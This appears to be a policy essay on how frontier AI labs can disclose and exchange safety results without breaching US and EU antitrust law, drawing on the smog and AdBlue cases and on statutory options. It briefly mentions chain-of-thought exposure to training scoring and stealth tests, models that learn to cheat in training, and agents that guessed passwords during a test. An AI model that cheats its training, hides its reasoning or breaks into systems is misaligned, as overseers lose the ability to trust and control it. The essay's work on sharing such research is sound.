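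Google's figures were especially useful to Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Readers of that post disagreed about whether this mattered, since the tasks may have rewarded only the final outcome. Google's figures make it harder to assume that such exposure is harmless, but they don't settle the question. Google's run was small and separate from any production model, and Anthropic saw no significant change in stealth tests when it reduced the exposure in a later model.

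Google gave away very little, since it published no code or recipe that a rival could use to improve a product. The main drawback for Google was having to admit the mistake. The same report is vague about the company's safeguards, and Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* attributes this vagueness to trade secrets. A rival can look for the same fault in its own system, though it cannot reproduce Google's run from the published figures. The post about Anthropic suggests a simple test, in which the rival changes only the written reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

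### Choosing how to disclose

Publishing in full makes sense for results that are useful to many labs and have little spillover or potential for misuse, such as a test for deception or a method shown on an open model. It lets people outside the labs find mistakes and build on the work. For example, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to reproduce an earlier study of models that learn to cheat in training, and then ran follow-up experiments. The lab may still want to hold back some test questions to keep them out of training data.

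A lab can publish a finding without the method when the warning is useful on its own and others can check it on their own models. Google's penalty result is a good example. This works much less well for a new training method, because a rival that knows only the score cannot use the method or tell whether the score was luck.

A confidentiality agreement is the better choice for an unfixed vulnerability or a training method that depends on private details. It should specify who may see the material, what they may use it for, and whether the receiver may train on any of it. Such an agreement works better for files than for ideas, because a company can delete a dataset but its researchers cannot forget a trick that also makes training cheaper. It therefore gives the sender little protection if the main worry is spillover.

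An intermediary can help when a rival needs to know whether a claim is true but does not need to see the evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

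The terms an intermediary works under matter as much as the choice of intermediary. Under an arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR employees work inside Anthropic and can publish without its approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Labs that exchange results through an intermediary could adopt the same redaction rules. An intermediary still cannot pass on a training method without revealing it, so it is better suited to verifying results and comparing failures across companies.

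A lab should withhold a result if it contains a customer's secrets that the lab cannot remove, if it would help attackers more than defenders, or if it would mainly speed up a rival's capability research. The lab can often still disclose that the problem exists. It should set a date to reconsider, because a vulnerability may need to stay secret only until the affected companies have fixed it.

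## Testing a sharing arrangement against antitrust law

Once a lab knows which parts of a result it is willing to send, its lawyers can ask whether the exchange would restrict competition. Most exchanges of safety results would not. The legal risk comes mainly from what else the companies tell or promise each other, such as when they will release a model or which safety features they will hold back.

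### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A literal reading would cover most business contracts, since a company that promises its whole output to one customer cannot sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long held that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

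A violation requires an agreement between independent companies. A lab that decides alone to delay a model, or to copy a precaution that a rival has announced, has not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel behaviour is not enough, even if each company takes the others' behaviour into account. But an agreement does not have to be written down, and a nod in a working group can be enough.

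Felstead warns that labs may attract suspicion if they come to specialise in different products, even without an explicit agreement. Section 1 applies to such specialisation only if the labs had an unspoken understanding, not if each lab simply chose the products it expected to earn the most from.

Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without asking about their actual effects or hearing a justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output are usually in this category, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes.

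Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out the usual steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

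The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue over a sharing arrangement, and a private party that wins normally recovers three times its loss. Labs therefore cannot rely only on the goodwill of current officials.

### Why a research finding is not an output restriction

An output restriction leaves customers with fewer products or makes them wait longer. Suppose lab A sends lab B a method that makes a model less deceptive. Each lab can still decide what to build, when to release it, what to charge and whether to use the method. Customers may get two less deceptive models instead of one.

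A challenger could argue that labs do less research when they expect to receive each other's results, as firms do in Kamien and colleagues' model of joint ventures without coordinated spending. A court would assess that argument under the rule of reason, and the challenger would need evidence that research had fallen and that competition had been harmed.

Felstead similarly expects that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research would rarely raise serious concerns. But he sees a considerable risk that a contract to pause development would be per se illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight likewise distinguishes a promise to slow development together from joint safety research in which each lab sets its own timelines.

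### Terms that bring sharing closer to a restraint

The most obvious danger is sharing competitively sensitive information, such as release dates, prices and product plans, because it helps rivals coordinate instead of compete. Suppose labs A and B both plan to release a model in March, and A learns that B's model will not be ready until July. A no longer has to hurry or attract customers with a low price.

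People who worry about a race to the bottom on safety might welcome this, because A now has four more months for testing. Antitrust law treats the reduced competitive pressure as a harm, because customers may wait longer and pay more. A lab that shares its schedule to slow the race therefore creates the effect that the law is meant to prevent.

American courts generally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even exchanges of price data can make a market more efficient. But an exchange can be evidence of an unspoken agreement on prices or timing, and such an agreement may be per se illegal. The risk is greater when an industry has few companies and the information is recent, concerns future plans and identifies a particular company. Frontier AI has few companies, so labs need to be careful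 about what information they share.

A company can unintentionally reveal its plans through the files it shares. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. A rival that sees a nearly finished model, for example, can guess that a launch is close. Demonstrating a method on a small, openly available model avoids this problem too.

Withholding a result from outsiders can also restrict competition. If large customers began to require a safety test that only five labs had, a sixth lab might lose business however safe its model was. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat exclusion from a cooperative as per se illegal unless, for example, the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. A group can still refuse a company that would not keep dangerous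 material secure, if the group applies the same security rules to its own members.

A duty to stop independent research is harder to defend. If five labs assign the study of deception to lab A and forbid the other four to study it, customers lose four chances of a better method. The labs can divide up the work to avoid duplication, but each should remain free to study whatever it likes. The NCRPA limits antitrust exposure for joint research, but it does not cover restrictions on members' other research unless they are reasonably needed to protect proprietary information. Felstead quotes the Act's exclusion for dividing markets but omits this one, which matters more to a research exchange.

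A promise to do a minimum amount of safety research carries less antitrust risk than a limit on that research. The promise also addresses the free riding that Kamien and colleagues found.

### The American smog case

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors over an alleged conspiracy that Pop History Dig dates from 1953 to 1969. In 1955, the companies had signed an agreement to license their pollution-control patents to one another. On its face, the agreement resembled what people now want from AI labs, since it let competitors share technology that protected the public.

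The government objected to how the companies used the arrangement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reports a further allegation that the companies installed devices only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

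The alleged motive is easy to understand, because the devices raised the cost of a car by up to $50 and most of the benefit went to people who breathed the air rather than to the person who paid. No company would want to add them first. An agreement to wait would have protected all of them from a rival that sold cleaner cars, and from regulators who could cite that rival as proof that the technology worked.

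No court found that the industry had delayed clean cars. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and the companies settled the civil case in 1969 without admitting liability. States and cities that wanted triple damages tried to join the case and asked for an admission, but the court refused. In later private lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of a specific delay was not at issue, according to the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The case is therefore useful mainly as a guide to what the government was prepared to challenge.

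Chrysler had predicted that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and it was partly right. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) explains that the decree settling the case prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls. A group accused of misusing a research exchange can therefore lose the exchange.

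The court replaced those terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which is a better model for AI labs. It prohibited agreements to delay installation or otherwise restrain each company's decision about when to install, but expressly allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. The companies also had to send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements with other manufacturers, including any that restricted publicity about their research. Labs that want to limit publication of a dangerous result should likewise record why, so that the restriction does not look like an attempt to hide a technology that regulators might require.

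### Why safety is not a defence for suppressing competition

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), lab executives' sincere belief that competition is making AI dangerous would not justify an agreement to compete less.

The society's code of ethics banned engineers from submitting competitive bids. A customer had to choose an engineer before negotiating the price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed.

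The Court held that a judge applying the rule of reason asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society argued that competition itself was harmful, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court made no exception for large projects that affect public safety. But it left room for a narrower ethical rule against deceptively low bids, because such a rule could help customers without preventing them from comparing prices.

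An AI lab therefore cannot defend an agreement to suppress competition merely by showing that the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns against weighing safety benefits against competitive harm, partly because this precedent arguably rules it out. Other experts in the same survey think existing law can accommodate legitimate safety cooperation. These views are compatible because an exchange that doesn't suppress competition does not need to be defended on safety grounds.

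If an exchange includes a restriction, the labs should be able to explain how it leads to better products, lower costs or faster research. Capability spillover would help their case because it gives customers better models. A virology test offers customers less, but sharing it also gives the labs little opportunity to restrict competition.

### Article 101 and the AdBlue case

The main European rule, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. A lab that receives a rival's launch date and says nothing may have taken part in one, because European courts presume that companies use what they learn from competitors.

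A restriction "by object" is harmful by its nature, so the European Commission does not have to prove its effects. Such restrictions are the closest European equivalent of per se illegality, but companies can still try to justify them under Article 101(3). They must show that the agreement improves production, distribution or technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also contain only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place.

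The European Commission applied the rule to safety-related technology in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. According to the Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about average AdBlue consumption.

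The size of a car's AdBlue tank and the distance it travels between refills affect how well it can clean its exhaust. A car that uses one litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres can travel 16,000 kilometres on a 16-litre tank. If it used twice as much to clean the exhaust better, it would need a refill after 8,000 kilometres. A company that wanted a cleaner car would have to fit a larger tank or ask customers to refill more often. Once the companies had agreed on tank sizes and ranges, each had less reason to fear that a rival would clean exhaust better than the law required.

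CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the Commission's press release, describes the carmakers' collusion as a restriction by object that limited technical development. The Commission did not need to find that any car broke emission standards. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

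CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports that the companies argued smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient, and that BMW called the case "uncharted territory" for antitrust law. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was the first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development. Companies that did the same today probably could not expect that reduction.

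On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about eight forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. The letter is not a binding decision, but it is unusually useful to labs because it gives reasons. Six of the examples translate easily:

| What the car makers did together | Why the department accepted it | A comparable step for AI labs |
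|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set the doses for its own cars | Build shared safety-training software but choose settings separately |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | Study one method together while remaining free to pursue others |
| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning | Agree on a format for incident reports |
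| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Agree on minimum safety tests that any lab may exceed |
| Discussed the supply of AdBlue | They could share demand data only if it was anonymous and aggregated | Publish incident totals that do not identify a lab |
| Prepared a position on proposed laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | Comment jointly on a bill without coordinating products |

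Under both the American and European cases, competitors may develop and share safety technology, but they may not agree to limit how well or how soon each uses it. For example, AI labs can share a method for reducing deception, but they cannot agree not to reduce it further than the law requires.

### The European exemption for joint research

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* is a block exemption, a rule that declares a category of agreements lawful in advance if they meet its conditions. It covers joint research and research that one party pays another to do, and it applies until mid-2035.

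The agreement must give every party full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use, as soon as they are available. If the parties do not exploit the results jointly, each must also give the others any existing know-how they need to use the results. A party may charge for access, but not so much that it effectively prevents it. These conditions could be difficult for a frontier lab, because a rival may be unable to use the lab's method for making models safer without its secret training techniques.

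Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% when they sign. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain that companies normally calculate this share from the previous year's sales. Two labs with shares of 10% and 8% would qualify, but the five largest labs together would almost certainly exceed the limit in any plausible market for general-purpose models.

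No market-share limit applies to research that is not yet closely related to a specific product or technology. A basic study of why training produces deception might qualify, but a method that improves the labs' current chatbots probably would not. Companies that exceed the limit have to assess their agreement individually under Article 101, but exceeding it does not make the agreement illegal or create a presumption against it.

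Some terms remove the protection regardless of the companies' market share, including price fixing, limits on output, and restrictions on independent research in an unrelated field. The companies must also be free to continue working independently in the same field once the joint research ends.

Under the regulation, research is "joint" if the companies use a common team, entrust the work to a third party together or divide the research among themselves. Labs that only swap results their agents have already produced do none of these things, so they would probably need an individual assessment even if they were small, unless they also agreed in advance on a shared research programme.

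### Case 1: open publication of an AI-generated method

Suppose Anthropic decides on its own to publish a method that its agents have developed, along with code that works on an open model. Section 1 does not apply because Anthropic has not made an agreement with anyone. Publishing the method also makes it available to companies outside the main group of labs, so publishing is unlikely to shut competitors out.

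The same is normally true under Article 101. But a public announcement can become part of a concerted practice if it reveals to rivals how the company intends to compete. A statement that Anthropic will adopt the method only when OpenAI does could encourage OpenAI to wait as well. Anthropic should therefore publish the method without its product plans, and check any transcripts for those plans before publishing them, even though nobody at the company wrote the transcripts.

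### Case 2: a private exchange among five labs

Suppose five leading labs agree to send one another safety methods, code and lists of failed attempts. Each remains free to use or ignore the material, do its own research and publish its own results. This is clearly an agreement, but a US court would judge it under the rule of reason. It would probably pass, because the labs could show that it avoids repeated work and improves their products.

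In Europe, the labs would need an individual assessment, because they only exchange finished results and their combined market share is probably above 25%. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the main concerns are that greater transparency can lead to collusion and that competitors outside the exchange can be put at a disadvantage. A method for detecting deception reveals little about a rival's strategy, but a complete training recipe could reveal which abilities the rival's next model will have.

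The labs can reduce the first risk with a clean team, a small group that examines sensitive material but does not make product decisions. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that companies can use clean teams or independent trustees in any form of cooperation, although the practice comes from mergers. To reduce the second risk, the labs should publish objective conditions for joining.

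The arrangement would become much riskier if the labs had to stop their own research or get the group's permission before using a result. Neither term is necessary for an exchange, so the simple solution under both legal systems is to remove them.

### Case 3: a pooled grant fund

Suppose the same five labs pay into a fund that supports university research and publishes the results. The fund increases the amount of research and leaves the labs free to compete, so it should easily pass review under the rule of reason. The labs should still use an outside accountant if contributions depend on confidential revenue or computing figures.

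The European rules treat research that companies jointly entrust to a university as joint research. The companies in the fund might together exceed the 25% market-share limit, but an individual assessment should still be favourable because publication gives everyone access to the results and universities generally do not compete with the labs. For basic research that is not yet tied to a product, the exemption may apply without this limit.

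The fund must not become a way to control what its members use. For example, the labs could not agree to reject an independent company's safety tool or to cap the price they would pay for it. The Justice Department accused the American car makers of doing something similar with outside patents. A rule against funding rival projects would also be hard to justify, because members can support the common fund without giving up other research.

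### Case 4: incident reports that mention release dates

Suppose lab A tells the other four labs that its agents guessed passwords during a test, and that it will release the affected model on 14 March. The release date does not help the other labs find or fix the same problem, but they now know when they will face a new competing model.

Under the rule of reason, sharing an incident report has an obvious benefit that sharing a launch date lacks. But if several labs changed their launch dates after sharing incident reports, a challenger could use the reports as evidence of an unspoken agreement. In Europe, sharing a future launch date could itself be a restriction by object, and a single message may be enough to establish a concerted practice.

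Lab A should write "an unreleased model" and leave out the launch date. If the matter is urgent, it can instead ask the recipients to check their systems within two days. A recipient that still gets a launch date should object in writing, keep the message away from its product staff and ask for a corrected version. Quietly deleting the message would leave no evidence that the recipient had rejected the information.

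An independent intermediary could remove dates before passing on reports. It would also need to check for indirect clues, such as a test schedule that ends the day before a planned launch.

### Case 5: a promise not to adopt a safety feature first

Suppose the labs develop a feature that makes models refuse a larger share of dangerous requests. It also annoys some customers, so the labs promise each other that none of them will adopt it before the others. They can all use the same technology, but they have agreed not to compete on safety.

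A promise to delay a shared feature closely resembles the allegation in the American smog case. A US court could treat the promise as a per se illegal restriction on what each lab offers, and under *Professional Engineers* the labs could not argue that customers are better off without this competition. The European Commission could rely on the AdBlue decision to treat the promise as a restriction by object on technical development. The labs would have little chance of justifying it under Article 101(3), because they can share the feature without agreeing to delay it.

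The labs could instead recommend a minimum safety standard and leave each member free to adopt it at any time and to exceed it. This resembles the minimum quality requirements that the Commission's competition department accepted for car parts. But a binding promise to release no model without the feature would need closer examination, even if it allowed early adoption, because it would keep a lab's model off the market if the lab could not finish the feature on time. The agreement would then start to look like an output restriction again.

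## Getting legal certainty before sharing

A lab's lawyers may conclude that an exchange of safety results is probably lawful and still advise against it, because an antitrust suit is expensive even for a company that wins. American labs can reduce this risk now by notifying the government of a joint research venture, and they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. General guidance on AI safety or a new exemption would cover more cases, but the labs would have to wait for officials or Congress to act.

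### Notification under the NCRPA

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) began in 1984 as a law on joint research, after supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. It requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, even if the companies have not notified the government. If they have, a plaintiff that wins can recover only its actual loss, so a rival that proved a loss of $50 million would receive $50 million instead of the usual $150 million. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they defeat a frivolous claim.

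Joint ventures for research or production can file, as can organisations that develop standards. According to archived instructions from the Department of Justice, a joint venture must file within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The filing stays confidential except for a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These notices can contain very little information. For example, the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2023) reports that a research group on electric vehicles and energy storage filed because its membership had changed.

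The Act's broad definition of a joint venture, which Felstead quotes, includes experiments, the testing of models, and the collection and exchange of research information. Labs that only swap finished results could therefore qualify in the United States, although such swaps probably do not meet the European definition of joint research. Felstead expects the Act to cover labs that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

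He also points out that the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. It may not cover researchers at two labs who share results informally. The labs should sign a short agreement even if they trust each other, and they need one anyway to file.

The Act does not cover exchanges about costs, sales, profits, prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also does not cover agreements to divide markets, or most agreements that restrict or require the supply of a product. A promise to delay a model is therefore not covered, which is one reason Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection as only partial for labs that want to slow down together. Labs that exchange safety results lose little from these exclusions, because they should leave such terms out of their agreements anyway.

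Notification does not prevent a lawsuit, and it limits damages only for conduct within its scope. If the labs describe their venture as "testing" and later exchange training methods, a plaintiff could argue that the notification never covered those methods. The labs can be specific, since the details stay confidential. The main drawback is that potential plaintiffs can learn from the public notice who the members are. For labs that already have a written agreement, this drawback seems small compared with the benefit of cutting the possible damages by two-thirds.

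### Asking for a business review letter

A business review letter states whether the Justice Department intends to challenge conduct that a company proposes. The company sends a written request to the head of the department's Antitrust Division, which may ask for documents and make its own inquiries. Under the department's published rules, the division can then state its present intention or decline to do so. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows companies to rely only on a signed letter, not on an official's spoken assurances.

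Labs should request a business review before they start sharing. The Department of Justice's *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews* (2013) explains that the division usually refuses requests about conduct already under way. Labs that already exchange some information could instead ask about an expansion they have not yet begun.

The Department of Justice has said it will try to answer certain requests within 60 to 90 days if companies supply specified documents at the outset. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) warned in July that an answer might take longer than three to six months because the division handling the requests was short of staff. AI agents produce results far faster than that, so seeking a letter for each result makes no sense. Labs should instead describe a standing programme in their request, including the kinds of material they will exchange and the topics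 they will exclude.

The government can move faster in an emergency. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* lists expedited procedures for hurricanes and COVID-19. In 2020, the agencies promised to answer urgent public-health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar procedure would suit labs that need to investigate a dangerous failure together.

Asking also brings publicity, because the division releases both the request and its reply when it answers. The supporting information normally follows within 30 days, according to an archived Department of Justice description. A company can ask the division to withhold sensitive business details. It can also withdraw the request if it expects a bad answer, but by then the division has read its documents.

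No frontier lab appears to have announced a request for a letter about exchanging safety results. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, said in September 2026 that no frontier lab had even asked his office for a meeting. A lab could have applied since then without outsiders knowing, because the division publishes requests only when it answers them.

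In 2000, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. The plan excluded competitively sensitive information such as prices. An exchange between AI labs that excluded the same kind of information would have a good chance of a similar answer.

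Even a favourable letter describes only the division's present intention. New leaders can take a different view, and the division had at least two heads in 2026. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers the procedure more onerous than general guidance. But unlike guidance, a letter applies to the actual agreement the labs want to sign.

### What agency guidance would add

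From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued jointly. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered groups whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Neither zone protected agreements that were per se illegal.

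Felstead doubts that these safety zones would have helped frontier labs. The five largest labs together would exceed the 20% limit, and there might not be three comparable research efforts outside the group. An exchange between two labs would have been more likely to qualify. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared methods for reducing deception, for example, they could have pointed to similar work at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, if those companies were doing it. But the exchange would have stopped qualifying as more labs joined, which is when it would do the most good.

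The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. As chairman, he later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. They later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May (Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). aicentral reports that they had issued no replacement by July. In November, several antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still calling for guidance on AI safety. One submission to the inquiry recommended a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market. The European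 exemption has the same limit, so the safety zone would exclude the same large groups.

The agencies could also update their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, an option Woodward said the government was considering. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the statement treats sharing technical information about threats as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns and distinguishes this information from prices, costs, customers and strategic plans.

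An incident report about agents that break into computers fits this model easily, but a method for training an AI to be honest does not, because it is neither a threat signature nor a defence against hackers. An updated statement should therefore explicitly mention safety tests, training methods and records of failed attempts. Labs would then know they could share these without each group requesting its own letter. The agencies could still withdraw the statement later, as they did with the 2000 guidelines.

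### A statutory exemption

Congress can give stronger protection by passing a law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) exempts companies from the antitrust laws when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats or defences against them. The exemption also applies to private lawsuits. It does not permit price fixing, market division, or exchanges of price information or plans for future competition, so labs could not use it to share launch dates.

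The Act probably covers some safety results already. For example, if an agent exploits a flaw in widely used software, the lab can describe the flaw to its rivals as a cyber threat. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act also covers relevant safety research, but he recommends that Congress say so explicitly. A lab would take a considerable risk if it relied on the current wording to share a general method against deception.

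It would also rely on a law that may soon expire. According to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), CISA 2015 briefly lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI.

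Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate failed that month to open debate on its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Although this dispute isn't about AI safety, it shows how an exemption can get caught up in other political disputes after Congress has passed it.

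The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar law for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The draft of May 2025, which Felstead quotes and supports, would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate the risk. The institute would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. A lab that misjudged the law would have to end the exchange but would not owe damages to private plaintiffs.

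This is a sensible way to divide the risk, but the exemption's wording is loose. A lab could argue that a rival's launch date relates to a frontier model risk because other companies need time to prepare for the model. Congress could prevent this by copying the exclusions in CISA 2015.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not agreed on a final version by early November, so labs cannot yet rely on the exemption.

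Almost none of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption. One recalled that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected an exemption to become outdated as the technology changed, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily. Both objections are weaker against a law that covers only research exchanges and expires after a few years, though the lapse of CISA 2015 shows the disadvantage of an expiry date.

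### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least to permit them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

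OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and welcomed federal safety requirements, but he said that labs could begin the work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Three days after the essay, his colleague Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil reports that Lehane compared this to safety cooperation between airlines.

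Amodei and Altman could both be right, because some safety work needs no waiver while an agreement about the pace of development carries a serious legal risk. But a single conversation can cover both, since two labs discussing a dangerous failure may quickly move on to whether either should postpone a release.

Ferguson objected that the companies were asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said, as quoted by Mondaq. New rules could make it costly for small companies to enter the market, while an exemption would let established ones coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

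This is a strong objection to a broad exemption, especially one that would permit a joint slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for such an exemption. The objection is much weaker against an exemption for safety results that the labs also make available to smaller companies, since access to the results would help those companies compete.

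Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety did not need an exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Woodward also thought the current framework was sufficient and offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

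It is encouraging for labs that Kanter and Woodward agree, because this suggests that neither a Democratic nor a Republican administration would be likely to sue over a simple exchange of results. But their remarks don't give labs the legal certainty of a signed letter. In Semafor's interview *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, who was acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in April, was open to new approaches but said that the division monitored information sharing in AI.

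The White House has since encouraged the companies to talk. Six companies agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards under an accord of 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and does not change antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Labs should therefore take the same precautions at these meetings as at any meeting of competitors.

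### Whether antitrust law has stopped an exchange

Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter lawful cooperation, because a lab has to consider the cost of an investigation and the damage to its reputation as well as the chance of losing in court. Kanter's view of the law does not refute this, because a company can expect to win and still prefer to avoid the case.

There is little evidence that antitrust law has stopped AI companies from sharing safety results. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help clarify whether and how labs could collaborate on safety standards. This shows that the company was concerned, but it does not identify an exchange that the law prevented. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's public models in 2025, but a wish to protect unreleased models from a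 competitor would explain this equally well.

The labs' behavior suggests that antitrust law is not the main obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly worked together against Chinese companies that copied their models, which also required sharing information. They evidently accepted the legal risk when the exchange protected their own products. A lab gains less from giving away a safety result, so it may withhold it for the same commercial reasons that lead to free riding. If lawyers had blocked an important exchange, the labs would probably have asked for a meeting before Woodward pointed out that they had not.

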